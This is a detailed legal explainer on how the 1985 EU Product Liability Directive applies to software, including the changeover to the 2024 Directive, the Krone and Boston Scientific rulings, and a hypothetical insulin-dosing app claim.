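# The 1985 EU Product Liability Directive and its application to software

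## What the 1985 Directive covers and which claims it still governs

*Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), from the Council of the European Communities, makes producers liable for damage caused by defects in their products, and the injured person does not have to prove that the producer was careless. It was written when consumer products were physical things and does not mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a program supplied on its own is a "product". Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly includes software. The new directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so anyone harmed by an older program still has to rely on the 1985 text.

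A directive sets rules that EU member states must put into national law by a deadline. Each state passes its own statute to do this, and claimants sue under that statute. Member states had three years from 30 July 1985 to implement the 1985 Directive. Britain, then a member, passed its Consumer Protection Act in 1987, and Germany passed its Produkthaftungsgesetz (Product Liability Act) in 1989. A national court that is unsure what the Directive means can ask the Court of Justice, the EU court in Luxembourg, whose answer binds courts throughout the EU.

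Article 13 of the Directive preserves two older kinds of claim, negligence and contract, so an injured person can plead them together with a claim under the Directive. In negligence, the claimant has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which for software usually means finding out how the developer designed and tested the program. In contract, the claimant relies on a promise, and so normally needs a contract with the person sued. A bystander has none, and a buyer's contract is often with a shop, not with the manufacturer. A claim under the Directive requires neither carelessness nor a contract. Article 12 also prevents producers from excluding liability under the Directive in their terms, which matters for software because licence agreements often disclaim liability.

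### How the Directive came about

The argument for no-fault liability came largely from California. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traces it to Roger Traynor, a judge and later chief justice of the state's Supreme Court. Traynor set it out in a concurring opinion in *Escola v Coca Cola Bottling Company of Fresno* in 1944 and won a majority for it almost twenty years later in *Greenman v Yuba Power Products*. He argued that a manufacturer can bear the loss from a defective product better than the injured consumer, because it can insure against such injuries and add the premium to the price. Every buyer then pays slightly more and gets something close to accident insurance with the product. Liability on this view spreads risk and does not imply wrongdoing.

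Hans-Claudius Taschner, the European Commission official in charge of the project, adopted this reasoning. It appears in the Directive's second recital (the recitals are the reasons given before the articles), which calls liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technological production.

The Commission published a first draft of the Directive in 1976 and a revised one in 1979, but the dispute over whether liability should depend on fault went on until 1985. Industry warned of a flood of claims. According to Wagner, it eventually accepted the label of strict liability in return for several concessions. Courts judge a product by the safety people could expect when the producer released it, and a better product released later does not by itself prove a defect. A producer can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the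 scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of release. The Directive does not cover small property losses. Member states could also cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

The first two concessions brought questions typical of negligence back into a law meant to avoid them. A developer that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable, since care is not in itself a defence. But a claimant must show more than that a program did harm, and arguing about what users could expect of it at release can come close to arguing about whether the developer did a good enough job.

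The only substantial amendment concerned food, not computers. The original text exempted unprocessed farm products and game. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 1999/34/EC* (1999) removed the exemption, partly to restore consumers' confidence in food, and left a definition of "product" that covers all movables and electricity. The Commission had to report on the Directive every five years, but according to Wagner those reports gave no serious impetus for reform until digital products became a political priority in 2019.

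### Elements of a claim, and whom to sue

A claim succeeds if each of these is true:

1. The thing that did the harm is a product, meaning a movable (Article 2).
2. The defendant is its producer, or someone the Directive treats as its producer (Article 3).
3. The product was defective: it lacked the safety which a person is entitled to expect (Article 6).
4. The claimant suffered damage of a kind that counts (Article 9).
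5. The defect caused that damage (Article 4, which also puts the burden of proving damage, defect and causation on the claimant).
6. The producer has no defence under Article 7, and the claim is within the time limits of Articles 10 and 11.

"Producer" covers the manufacturer of the finished product, the maker of a component or raw material, and any firm that presents itself as the producer by putting its name or trade mark on the product. A business that imports a product into the EU to sell, lease or otherwise distribute it is also responsible as a producer. If nobody can identify the producer, a shop or other supplier counts as the producer unless it tells the injured person within a reasonable time who made the product or who supplied the product to it. The same applies to an imported product that does not identify the importer, even if it names the foreign manufacturer.

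When several of these firms are liable for the same damage, Article 5 makes them jointly and severally liable. The injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them, leaving that firm to seek contributions from the others under national law. This helps when one of the firms is insolvent or on another continent.

These rules suit physical goods better than downloads. If a patient in Lisbon downloads an app directly from a developer in California, the developer is still the producer, but it is hard to identify a business that imported the app, and the patient may have no defendant that is easy to sue. The 2024 Directive adds authorised representatives, fulfilment companies and, in some circumstances, online platforms to the list of possible defendants.

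### Which losses count

Article 9 covers death and personal injury and sets no upper limit on compensation. National law determines whether an injured person also receives money for pain and suffering.

The Directive covers damage to property only if the damaged item is something other than the defective product itself, is of a type ordinarily intended for private use, and was used by the injured person mainly for private purposes. It therefore doesn't cover damage to a laptop that its owner uses mostly for work, even though laptops are ordinary consumer goods. Wagner criticises the exclusion of business property as an unfortunate result of treating product liability as consumer protection, since national law then has to supply a second set of rules for the same accident.

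The Directive does not cover pure financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. Someone hospitalised by a defective product can claim lost earnings as part of the injury, but someone whose accounting program miscalculates a tax bill has no claim, because the loss is only financial.

### An example: the insulin-dosing program

Ana, a hypothetical patient with diabetes, gets software on 1 March 2025 that calculates her insulin doses from her glucose readings. On 1 February 2026 the developer issues an update with a bug in how it converts between the two units used by glucose meters, which differ by a factor of about eighteen. On 10 June 2026 the software calculates a dose that is far too large. Ana receives the dose and collapses while cooking, and the pan she leaves on the stove starts a small fire.

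The software could have reached her in three forms:

- **Version A:** it is firmware inside an insulin pump, and the pump delivers the dose.
- **Version B:** it is an app that Ana downloaded, and it commands a pump from another manufacturer.
- **Version C:** it is an app that Ana downloaded, and it displays a number. Ana injects that amount herself.

Ana's legal position differs between the versions, although the bug and the injury are the same. In version A, she can sue the pump's manufacturer, because the pump is plainly a movable and the firmware is part of it. If the manufacturer bought the firmware from a software house, she can also try to hold that firm liable as the maker of a component. In versions B and C, the obvious defendant is the app's developer, and the claim depends on whether an app is a product.

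Ana's treatment and lost earnings come to €30,000. The fire destroys household goods worth €1,200, equipment worth €3,000 that she uses only for work, and the only copy of her private photo files. If she proves everything else, the two Directives would treat these losses as follows.

| Loss | Amount | 1985 Directive | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Household goods | €1,200 | €700 | €1,200 |
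| Work equipment | €3,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Photo files | no market price | €0 | covered in principle |
| Total | | €30,700 | €31,200, plus any loss on the files |

The €700 depends on how one reads the "lower threshold of 500 ECU" in Article 9, now €500. It could mean that the claimant must bear the first €500 of every property loss, or only that the loss must exceed €500. The recitals favour the first reading because they refer to "a deduction". On that reading, Ana recovers €1,200 less €500 for her household goods, and €30,700 in all. On the second, she recovers the full €1,200, and €31,200 in all.

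National laws differ on this. Germany's 1989 Act makes the injured person bear the first €500 of property damage. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, likewise calls the amount a *Selbstbehalt*, or deductible. Britain's 1987 Act bars property damage awards of £275 or less but deducts nothing from larger ones. So €30,700 is correct in a German or Austrian court but would be €500 too low under a statute like Britain's. The 2024 Directive abolishes the threshold.

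The claim for the photo files is more doubtful. Article 9 refers to an "item of property" and does not mention data, and Wagner reports heavy debate in some countries, including Germany, over whether data enjoy the same protection as tangible property. Ana's lawyer might argue that the cost of recovering the files is part of the damage to the drive that held them. However, the Swedish parliament (Sveriges riksdag), in *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), classes the loss or corruption of data as pure financial loss, which the 1985 Directive does not cover.

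The 2024 Directive settles the point by adding the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes to the kinds of damage it covers. The change may make little difference in practice. Wagner argues that an owner who can restore data from a backup suffers no loss, while the loss of irreplaceable data is mostly sentimental and so has no monetary value. The 2024 Directive allows compensation for such non-material losses only as far as national law does, so even the new law might give Ana nothing for her photographs.

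### The changeover on 9 December 2026

The date a product reached the market determines which Directive applies, regardless of when the accident happened or the lawsuit was filed. Article 21 of the 2024 Directive repeals the 1985 Directive from 9 December 2026, but the old rules continue to apply to products placed on the market or put into service before that date. Ana's software and its faulty update both came out before then, so the 1985 rules govern her claim even if she sues in 2028.

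As first published, the 2024 Directive applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 Directive continued to apply only to products marketed before that date, so neither covered products marketed on 9 December itself. In May 2026, the EU published a correction that changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026". The 1985 Directive therefore covers products marketed up to and including 8 December, and the 2024 Directive covers those marketed from 9 December.

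The 1985 Directive will continue to apply to some claims for years. Under Article 11, an injured person's rights end ten years after the producer put the specific item that caused the damage into circulation, unless proceedings have already begun. For a pump released on 8 December 2026, those rights would end in December 2036.

The dividing line is fairly easy to apply to physical goods. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use in the EU, so a pump that its maker delivers to a wholesaler on 7 December 2026 stays under the 1985 rules even if the patient buys it the following spring. Downloads are harder to classify, for example if a developer releases an app on 1 December and a user downloads it on the 20th. If the product is the program, it reached the market on the 1st and the old law applies to every user, but if each copy is a separate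 product, the new law applies to this user. The definition allows either reading. It is also unclear which law governs an old app that receives a dangerous update in 2027. The 2024 Directive starts a new ten-year period for a product that someone has substantially modified, which suggests that a large enough update could bring an old program under the new law, but Article 21 has no express rule to that effect.

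Some countries will not have written the 2024 Directive into national law in time. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), of the law firm Reed Smith, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its new act, on 8 October, and Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it covers standalone apps from 9 December. Austria will almost certainly be late. Januschewsky found on 4 December that the justice ministry's draft had been through consultation but that no government bill had reached parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027.

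Delay matters because a directive binds states and does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Until Austria legislates, someone injured by an app released there on 10 December 2026 cannot rely directly on the 2024 Directive against the developer. Austrian courts have to apply the existing statute, reading it in line with the new Directive as far as its wording permits. The old dispute about software could therefore extend to some programs released after the changeover in countries that legislate late. A claimant who loses out because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

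Great Britain has left the EU and keeps the 1987 Act, which follows the 1985 text, so the old model has no end date there. Northern Ireland, however, is still subject to certain EU rules on goods under the post-Brexit settlement, and CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, a law-firm briefing, lists it among the places that must implement the 2024 Directive by 9 December 2026.

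## Deciding whether the software is a product

Article 2 of the 1985 Directive defines a product as "all movables even if incorporated into another movable or into an immovable", and says that this includes electricity. It does not define "movable". Legal systems agree that the word excludes land and buildings, but disagree on whether it includes intangible things. French law counts company shares and debts as movables. The German text of the Directive uses *bewegliche Sache*, "movable thing", and the German Civil Code limits "things" to physical objects. The Court of Justice normally gives a term in a directive one meaning for the whole EU, so neither French nor German usage determines whether the Directive covers intangible things.

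Embedded software causes little dispute. If faulty firmware makes an insulin pump deliver too much insulin, the pump itself is an unsafe movable, so a court does not have to classify the firmware separately. Mantrov (2023) disagrees in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, arguing that if a program in a home heating appliance starts a fire, neither the appliance's manufacturer nor the program's developer is liable, because a program is not a movable. On that view, a carmaker would be liable if a cracked pipe made the brakes fail but not if a coding error did. This is hard to reconcile with Article 6, under which the test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, whichever part of it failed.

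If a separate firm wrote the firmware, a claim against it as the maker of a component is less likely to succeed. If the firm sent its code to the pump manufacturer as a file, it can argue that a file is not a movable and so cannot be a component. The dispute about standalone software can therefore affect a patient with a physical pump, for example if the pump's manufacturer is insolvent.

### Three views of standalone software

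Some lawyers hold that only tangible things are products. The Directive's vocabulary supports them, since raw materials, component parts and "industrially produced" movables are all terms for physical goods. The Directive also expressly includes electricity, so the drafters evidently knew that something intangible could injure people. Their naming only electricity suggests that they meant to leave out other intangible things. Liability without fault is also a heavy burden to place on an industry without saying so expressly.

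Software companies also argue that a program cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to a device or acts on its output, so the firm that makes the device or chooses the use is better placed to prevent harm. They point out that EU value added tax rules treat downloads as services, and that members of the World Trade Organization have never agreed whether a downloaded program is a good or a service.

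There are reasonable replies to all of these arguments. The drafters may have mentioned electricity only to prevent an argument like the one Germany's highest court accepted in the 1890s, when it refused to treat tapping a power line as theft because nobody had taken a physical object. Linklaters' *Liability for Software under the current Product Liability Directive* records another reply, that the drafters had no reason to mention other intangible products because in 1985 none were mass-produced for large numbers of users. That is slightly overstated, as shops were already selling packaged programs, but they sold them on disks. On risk, Wagner argues that liability should follow control, and the developer decides how a program behaves. The tax rules prove little, because they class every supply that is not a supply of goods as a service, for reasons unrelated to injuries.

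A compromise, popular for many years, treats software as part of the physical medium that carries it. A floppy disk or DVD is a movable, and a dangerous program makes the disk itself dangerous, so this approach needs no theory of intangible property. Sir Iain Glidewell, a judge in the English Court of Appeal, reasoned this way about sales law in *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996). He compared a disk containing a faulty program to a car repair manual containing wrong instructions. The instructions are part of the manual, so the buyer has received defective goods.

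The carrier view is weak because it makes liability depend on how the program was delivered. In *St Albans* the supplier's employee installed the program from a disk and took the disk away, and Glidewell concluded that the customer had received no goods. Downloads raise the same problem. Defenders can answer that code is always stored on something physical, even if only the developer's server or the user's phone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in 2006, in a case about software rented over the internet. But the user already owned the phone, and its manufacturer did not supply the dangerous code, so it is odd to call the phone the defective product. Wagner thinks the carrier argument "was never convincing" and became irrelevant once disks disappeared from the market.

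Others hold that software is itself a product, however it reaches the user. They read the sentence about electricity as an example showing that a product need not be tangible. They also rely on the Directive's purpose of spreading the risks of modern production, since a developer distributes identical copies of one design to thousands of people and can insure against the harm as a carmaker can. The EU legislature can also expressly limit a rule to physical objects, as it did in the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive by defining goods as "tangible movable items", while the 1985 Directive's definition of a product covers "all movables".

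Opponents answer that a law's purpose can guide the choice between two possible meanings of its words but cannot add a meaning the words do not have. They argue that a consumer law passed 26 years later is weak evidence of what the drafters meant in 1985. The purpose argument is also limited by the recitals' reference to industrial production, which leads some writers to exclude software written to order for one customer, even if they accept that mass-market programs are products.

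Supporters of covering software often cite the European Commission's answer to written question 706/88, from a member of the European Parliament. They report that the Commission took the Directive to apply to software. Unlike a ruling of the Court of Justice, the answer would not bind a judge, who may still find it persuasive because the Commission drafted the proposal. The answer is also not a record of what the member states had agreed, since the Council, not the Commission, adopted the Directive, three years before the question.

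### The *Krone* judgment

The Court of Justice has come closest to the question in a case about an error in a newspaper's health column. On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a column by a member of a religious order who was an expert in herbal medicine. The column recommended applying a poultice of fresh grated horseradish for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain. The correct time was two to five minutes. A reader, identified by the Court as VI, left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and removed it only when a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain.

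VI sued the publisher and lost in two courts. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether a physical copy of a newspaper containing a wrong health tip could be a defective product. The Court ruled in *VI v KRONE* (2021) that it could not.

Gerard Hogan, the Advocate General (an adviser who gives the Court a reasoned opinion before it decides), had thought the case clear. Legh (2021) explains in *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* that Hogan accepted that a newspaper can be defective as an object, for instance because of a protruding staple or toxic ink, but VI's complaint was about its intellectual content. Hogan read the Directive as covering only tangible goods. He warned that the opposite result could make lawyers and accountants strictly liable for bad advice and threaten press freedom, and he thought legislators would have said so plainly if they had wanted that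 result.

The Court agreed with the outcome and reasoned in these steps:

1. The Directive applies to movables and not to services, and health advice is a service.
2. The advice could make the newspaper defective only if it belonged to the newspaper's inherent characteristics. These include its presentation and its use.
3. The advice concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper, which was merely its medium.
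4. Service providers and manufacturers fall under separate liability regimes. The Commission had proposed a directive on services in 1990, and it never became law.
5. Holding the publisher liable would erode the distinction between goods and services.

VI could still bring a claim based on fault or on another ground in national law. The court held only that a copy of a printed newspaper that gives inaccurate health advice about the use of a plant is not a defective product.

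*Krone* seriously weakens the carrier view. If printing words on paper does not bring them within the Directive, it is hard to see why storing code on a disk should. Glidewell's example of the repair manual would probably fail under the Directive too, whatever its position in English sales law. Wagner reads the judgment as rejecting any approach based on the storage medium instead of its contents.

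How much further *Krone* goes is disputed. On a broad reading, which Mantrov applies to all software, the Directive covers harm from a thing's physical properties but never from its contents. A narrower reading confines *Krone* to information that a person reads and decides to follow. VI prepared the poultice and applied it to her ankle herself, following advice that the Court classed as a service. Code that drives a motor, by contrast, makes the machine move whether or not anyone sees or believes the code.

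The narrow reading fits the reasoning better. The Court found no connection between the advice and the use of the newspaper. A program that controls a pump is used to control the pump, so an error in its code is a flaw in the very characteristic people want it for. The Court also did not decide whether a movable has to be tangible, although Hogan's opinion suggests that it does. Academic opinion on the judgment is mixed. *Product Liability for Information products?* (Machnikowski, 2022) agrees with the result but not with all the arguments for it.

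Even the narrow interpretation leaves difficult cases, because many physical products injure people only through the information they give. If a glucose meter shows a false reading, a patient who trusts it and takes the wrong dose is harmed. The meter is probably a defective product. The difference from *Krone* must be that the meter's purpose is to show a correct reading, and an app could have the same purpose.

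### *Software Incubator* and the meaning of "goods"

Three months after *Krone*, the Court of Justice ruled directly on software, but under the 1986 Commercial Agents Directive. That directive entitles some agents to a payment when a company ends its arrangement with them, provided they deal in goods. The Software Incubator, a British company, had promoted a program for Computer Associates until Computer Associates ended the arrangement. Customers received the program electronically, with a perpetual licence. In 2016 the High Court in London held that this was a sale of goods and awarded The Software Incubator £475,000 in compensation. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the UK Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether software delivered without a tangible medium is "goods" and whether supplying it under a perpetual licence is a "sale".

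The Advocate General's opinion was that "goods" need not be tangible, according to a summary by the law firm Fieldfisher. The Court agreed in September 2021. It treated goods as things that have a monetary value and can be traded, and saw no important difference between a program on a disk and the same program as a download. It also found that a perpetual licence for a fee gave the customer something close enough to ownership to count as a sale.

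*Software Incubator* helps a claimant under the 1985 Directive to answer the argument that trade law always treats downloads as services, but it does not decide the claim. The Court was interpreting "sale of goods" in a law meant to protect commercial agents, whereas Article 2 uses the word "product" in a law about injuries. The Court's reasoning about perpetual licences also does not obviously apply to a free app or a monthly subscription, although the 1985 Directive does not require a sale. Read together, the two judgments suggest that delivery should not matter, because the Court accepted in *Software Incubator* that a program supplied without a physical medium could be goods, and held in *Krone* that advice did not become a product by being supplied on one.

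### National positions

The Court of Justice has never decided whether standalone software is a product under the 1985 Directive, and neither Germany's Federal Court of Justice nor the UK Supreme Court has decided the question under its national statute. A claim's chance of success therefore varies by country.

Estonia's Law of Obligations Act lists computer software together with electricity in its definition of a product, so a claimant there does not need to show that software is a product under Article 2 of the Directive. The Estonian rule is probably valid whether or not the Directive covers software. If it does, the Act implements the Directive, and if it does not, software is outside the field that the Directive harmonises and Estonia can impose its own strict liability.

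Germany's 1989 Act covers movable things and electricity. A downloaded app may not qualify, because the Civil Code restricts "things" to physical objects. The 2006 ruling on rented software supports including apps, although that case concerned a contract, not an injury. Austria's Act is harder to apply to software because it refers to *tangible* movable things and to energy. If the Court of Justice ever held that the Directive includes software, Austrian judges would have to decide how broadly they could interpret that wording.

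In England the 1987 Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". English law has traditionally treated software on a disk or inside hardware as goods and a download as a service, according to Lewis Silkin's *Intangible software is goods under the Commercial Agents Directive* (2021). In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, examined liability for harm caused by AI. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises its view that the Act applies where AI is part of a physical product such as a robot, but that a system that is purely software is unlikely to count as goods. The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, but a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it. English courts may consider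 *Krone* but need not follow it, and Legh thinks they would very probably reach the same result.

### How newer laws answer the question

Article 4(1) of the 2024 Directive keeps the phrase "all movables" and adds software and digital manufacturing files, such as the designs that drive a 3D printer, to the list of things it includes. Software counts however it is supplied, and Wagner concludes that bespoke programs count too. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that sells such software in a package remains liable for all of it, including the parts volunteers wrote.

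Both sides in a dispute under the 1985 Directive can use the 2024 Directive. A claimant can cite Recital 13, which describes the change as a clarification and so suggests that software was already a product. A developer can answer that legislators would not have needed to add software to the definition if it were already included. Neither argument is strong, since the legislators of 2024 had no special knowledge of what those of 1985 intended.

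The same recital states that information is not a product, and gives as examples the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software". Wagner finds the source code example puzzling, because all software runs on source code, and suggests that the exclusion should apply only to pure information. An e-book with the horseradish mistake would then stay outside the new Directive, as the newspaper did outside the old one. Wagner would also exclude a smartphone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms. That seems right for an app that only displays a field guide, but less obviously right for one that analyses the user's photograph and identifies the mushroom as safe, because the program's own operation produces the mistake. The recital refers to software causing damage "through its execution", which would support treating the second app as a product.

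Britain may make a similar change. In December 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published the *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) for a project to consider, among other things, whether to widen the definition of "product" to software. Its provisional proposals followed on 8 October 2026 and are set out on its project page, *Product liability*. The definition would cover software and AI systems, whether supplied on a physical medium or digitally. It would also cover the design features of social media and other online platforms, which the 2024 Directive does not mention. A download would count as a supply. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year, so no new Act is imminent.

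### Applying the rules to Ana's claim

The table shows whether Ana's software would count as a product, or as part of one, under each interpretation of the 1985 Directive and under the 2024 Directive, which came too late to apply to her case.

| Version | Only tangible things | Carrier | Software as such | 2024 Directive, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: firmware in the pump | Yes, as part of the pump | Yes, as part of the pump | Yes | Yes |
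| B: app that commands a pump | No | Probably not, as she downloaded it | Yes | Yes |
| C: app that displays a dose | No | Probably not, as she downloaded it | Yes, unless *Krone* applies | Probably |

In version A she can sue the pump's manufacturer without entering the debate, unless the court adopts Mantrov's view.

In version B, Ana needs the court to accept that software is a product in its own right. The main obstacle is the word "movable". *Krone* is not a serious obstacle, because the app sends commands to the pump rather than giving Ana advice to follow. She would do well to ask for a reference to the Court of Justice on whether software is a product, which a national court of last resort would normally have to make if its decision depended on the point. In Estonia she could rely on the statute instead. She might also sue the pump's manufacturer on the ground that a safe pump would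 not deliver an absurdly large dose, but that claim would concern the pump's design rather than the bug.

Version C is the hardest. The developer will argue that the app gave Ana a number and she chose to inject that amount, so the case is the same as *Krone*, with insulin in place of horseradish. In its press release, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court summarised its ruling as covering inaccurate health advice about "the use of another physical item", which includes insulin. Ana's best answer is to compare the app with the glucose meter. The app calculated a dose from her own readings, which is its only purpose, whereas the newspaper printed the same advice for every reader. If the developer had sold the same code in a calculator, few lawyers would doubt that the calculator was a defective product.

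## Proving the defect, the damage and the causal link

Even if a court accepts that a program is a product, Article 4 of the 1985 Directive requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The damage is usually the easiest to prove, often with medical records and receipts. The defect and the causal link are harder, especially when the evidence is on the developer's servers.

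### The safety people are entitled to expect

To decide what safety a person is entitled to expect, a court must take all circumstances into account. Article 6 names three in particular:

- the presentation of the product, which includes its instructions and warnings
- the use that one could reasonably expect people to make of it
- the time when the producer put it into circulation

A better product released later is not enough to prove that the earlier one was defective, so a corrected version of a program is not enough either. However, its release notes may help the claimant find a defect.

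Under the Directive's recitals, whether a product is defective depends on its safety, not its fitness for use. A dosing app that crashes whenever the patient opens it is useless, but it is not normally dangerous if the patient can work out the dose another way. The distinction is less clear for products that people rely on to keep them safe, because a failure to work can itself make them unsafe, as when an insulin pump stops delivering insulin without sounding an alarm.

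The word "entitled" means that the court sets the standard, and people's actual expectations do not settle it. Burton (2001), in the English High Court case *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others*, pointed out that the public may expect too much or too little of a product or, if it is new, have no expectations at all. Hickinbottom (2016), in the same court in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*, gave the example of a patient who has spinal surgery after a proper warning of a 1% risk of paralysis. The patient does not expect to be paralysed, but is not entitled to expect that it will not happen. Software users may instead expect too little, because many have got used to buggy apps, but that does not entitle a developer to sell them a dangerous one.

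Jane Stapleton, a product liability scholar whom Hickinbottom quotes, calls the definition circular at best, because it relies on what people are entitled to expect, but a definition of defect should tell us what that is. Judges have had to decide case by case what people are entitled to expect.

Courts have not required claimants to explain why a product failed. The European Commission's *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018) describes a case in which the front brakes of a well-maintained, two-year-old motorbike seized and threw the rider off. He won because experts showed that the brakes must have been defective, and he did not have to identify a specific design or manufacturing error.

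### Suspect batches and circumstantial evidence

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice made it easier to prove a defect in a product that nobody has examined. The company had found that a component sealing some of its pacemakers could gradually degrade, draining the battery early and possibly stopping the device without warning. These pacemakers were 17 to 20 times more likely to fail than normal, according to In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*. The company recommended that surgeons consider replacing them and supplied free replacements. Two patients had theirs replaced, and nobody examined the old ones before they were destroyed. The patients' health insurers sued for the cost of the operations.

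The Court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a national court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the individual product was faulty. It reasoned that patients with such implants are especially vulnerable and so entitled to a particularly high level of safety, and that the devices had an "abnormal potential for damage". The insurers could also recover the cost of the replacement operations. For implanted defibrillators with a suspect magnetic switch, which the company had advised doctors to deactivate, the Court left the national court to decide whether deactivation was enough to overcome the defect.

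Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read it as limited to life-sustaining medical devices with a raised risk of premature failure, while Global Compliance News' *European Court of Justice defect and recoverable damages implications for manufacturers* suggests that its reasoning could also apply to safety equipment and other products. The second reading seems better where failure could be just as serious, since Article 6 has no special rule for implants. But the Court did not say how large an increase in risk is enough. The blog post *Don't skip a beat* criticises the ruling, arguing that manufacturers will pass the extra cost on to patients, some of whom will no longer be able to afford the devices.

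*W v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) concerned causation as well as defect. Mr W received a hepatitis B vaccine between late 1998 and mid-1999, developed symptoms in August 1999 and was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in November 2000. There was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. His lawyers relied on the timing, his previous good health and the lack of any family history of the disease.

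According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), national courts may accept circumstantial evidence if it is serious, specific and consistent, and if a defect is the most plausible explanation for the damage. They must also consider the producer's evidence. But neither legislatures nor courts may make a fixed list of facts automatic proof of causation, because that would undermine the burden of proof in Article 4.

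Eccleston-Turner and Cooper, in *C-621/15*, accuse the Court of distorting science and warn that the judgment may encourage distrust of vaccines. Wnukiewicz-Kozłowska and Drozdowska (2021), in *Causal Effect Relationship in Medical Cases*, approve of the ruling. The scientific objection is weaker for most software, because an expert can often run the program again and see what it does. A claimant who has lost her logs could cite *Sanofi Pasteur* to support relying on a sudden run of similar complaints after an update.

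### Whether benefits and costs count

No product is perfectly safe, so a court must decide how much risk is too much. English judges disagree about whether the court may consider the product's benefits, the cost of making it safer and whether the producer could have avoided the risk.

*A v National Blood Authority* concerned 114 people who caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products. Blood producers knew that an estimated 1% to 3% of donated blood carried the infection, but routine screening did not begin until September 1991. Burton held that the infected blood was defective and that avoidability, cost and benefit to society were irrelevant, except that benefit could help explain why an informed public accepted a risk. He had heard about twenty days of evidence on what the blood service should have done, and concluded that hearing that evidence was in effect a negligence trial.

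Burton also distinguished "standard" products, which are as the producer intended, from "non-standard" ones, such as an infected bag of blood among clean ones. He thought a harmful non-standard product would usually be easy to classify as defective. For a standard product, a court could compare its safety and price with those of rivals, but still could not ask what the producer should have done differently.

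In *Wilkes*, the steel shaft of an artificial hip broke three years after surgery. The maker had received 26 reports of broken shafts out of nearly 133,000 sold, or about 1 in 5,000. Hickinbottom held that the shaft was not defective. He rejected Burton's categories as unhelpful and read "all circumstances" to mean all relevant circumstances, which could include benefits, cost and how easily the maker could have reduced the risk. The claimant's expert proposed a thicker neck for the shaft, for example, but that might have required surgeons to remove more bone. Hickinbottom also treated compliance with safety standards and regulatory approval as evidence of safety, though not as a complete defence.

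Hickinbottom's reading fits the words of Article 6 better, since they contain no list of forbidden considerations. Burton's concern is still serious, because no-fault liability may save claimants little if they have to answer detailed evidence about design choices. The High Court largely followed *Wilkes* in *Gee v DePuy* in 2018, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice also weighs costs and benefits in design cases. The Court of Justice has not settled the point.

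### Applying the test to software

A plain coding error that can injure someone is a defect on either approach. It is hard to place in Burton's categories, because every copy has the same bug, which makes the product standard, but the program does not work as the developer intended, which makes it non-standard. The classification should not affect the result. Patients, for example, are entitled to expect a dosing program to do its arithmetic correctly, and an arithmetic error has no benefit to weigh against the danger.

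A notice that "this software may contain errors" is unlikely to help the developer much. Warnings affect what people are entitled to expect, but Article 12 prevents a producer from using one to exclude its liability. The notice is also too general for patients to act on without giving up the app. A warning not to use the app with a particular meter is more useful because it identifies the danger and how to avoid it.

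Security holes are harder to judge, because no developer can promise that nobody will break in. A court would have to consider how serious an attack could be and what protection people could expect when the software was released. A pump that accepts commands from any nearby phone without a password would probably be defective, but one breached by a new and very sophisticated attack might not be. If the pump was defective, Article 8 prevents the producer from reducing its liability by blaming the hacker.

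Burton's and Hickinbottom's approaches differ most when an AI system makes mistakes at a known rate. Suppose an app that checks photographs of moles misses 2% of melanomas, while doctors using the same photographs miss 5%. Under Hickinbottom's approach, the developer can argue that the app saves lives and that reducing its misses would cause many more false alarms. Burton would disregard that trade-off but compare the app with rival apps and ask whether the public knew of the risk and accepted it. He would also not let the patient argue that the developer should have trained the model better. The Directive does not specify whether the right comparison is with a doctor, another app or no check.

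A real case about airbags raised a similar problem. A driver swerved off the road to avoid an obstacle, and the car's sensors registered the shaking as a crash. A side airbag hit his neck and caused a stroke. According to the European Commission, the courts tried to determine whether the manufacturer had correctly calculated the risk of such a malfunction. The driver lost twice, but a higher court set those decisions aside, and the case then settled. An airbag that never deployed by mistake would probably also fail to deploy in some real crashes, so one mistaken deployment does not show that the design was defective.

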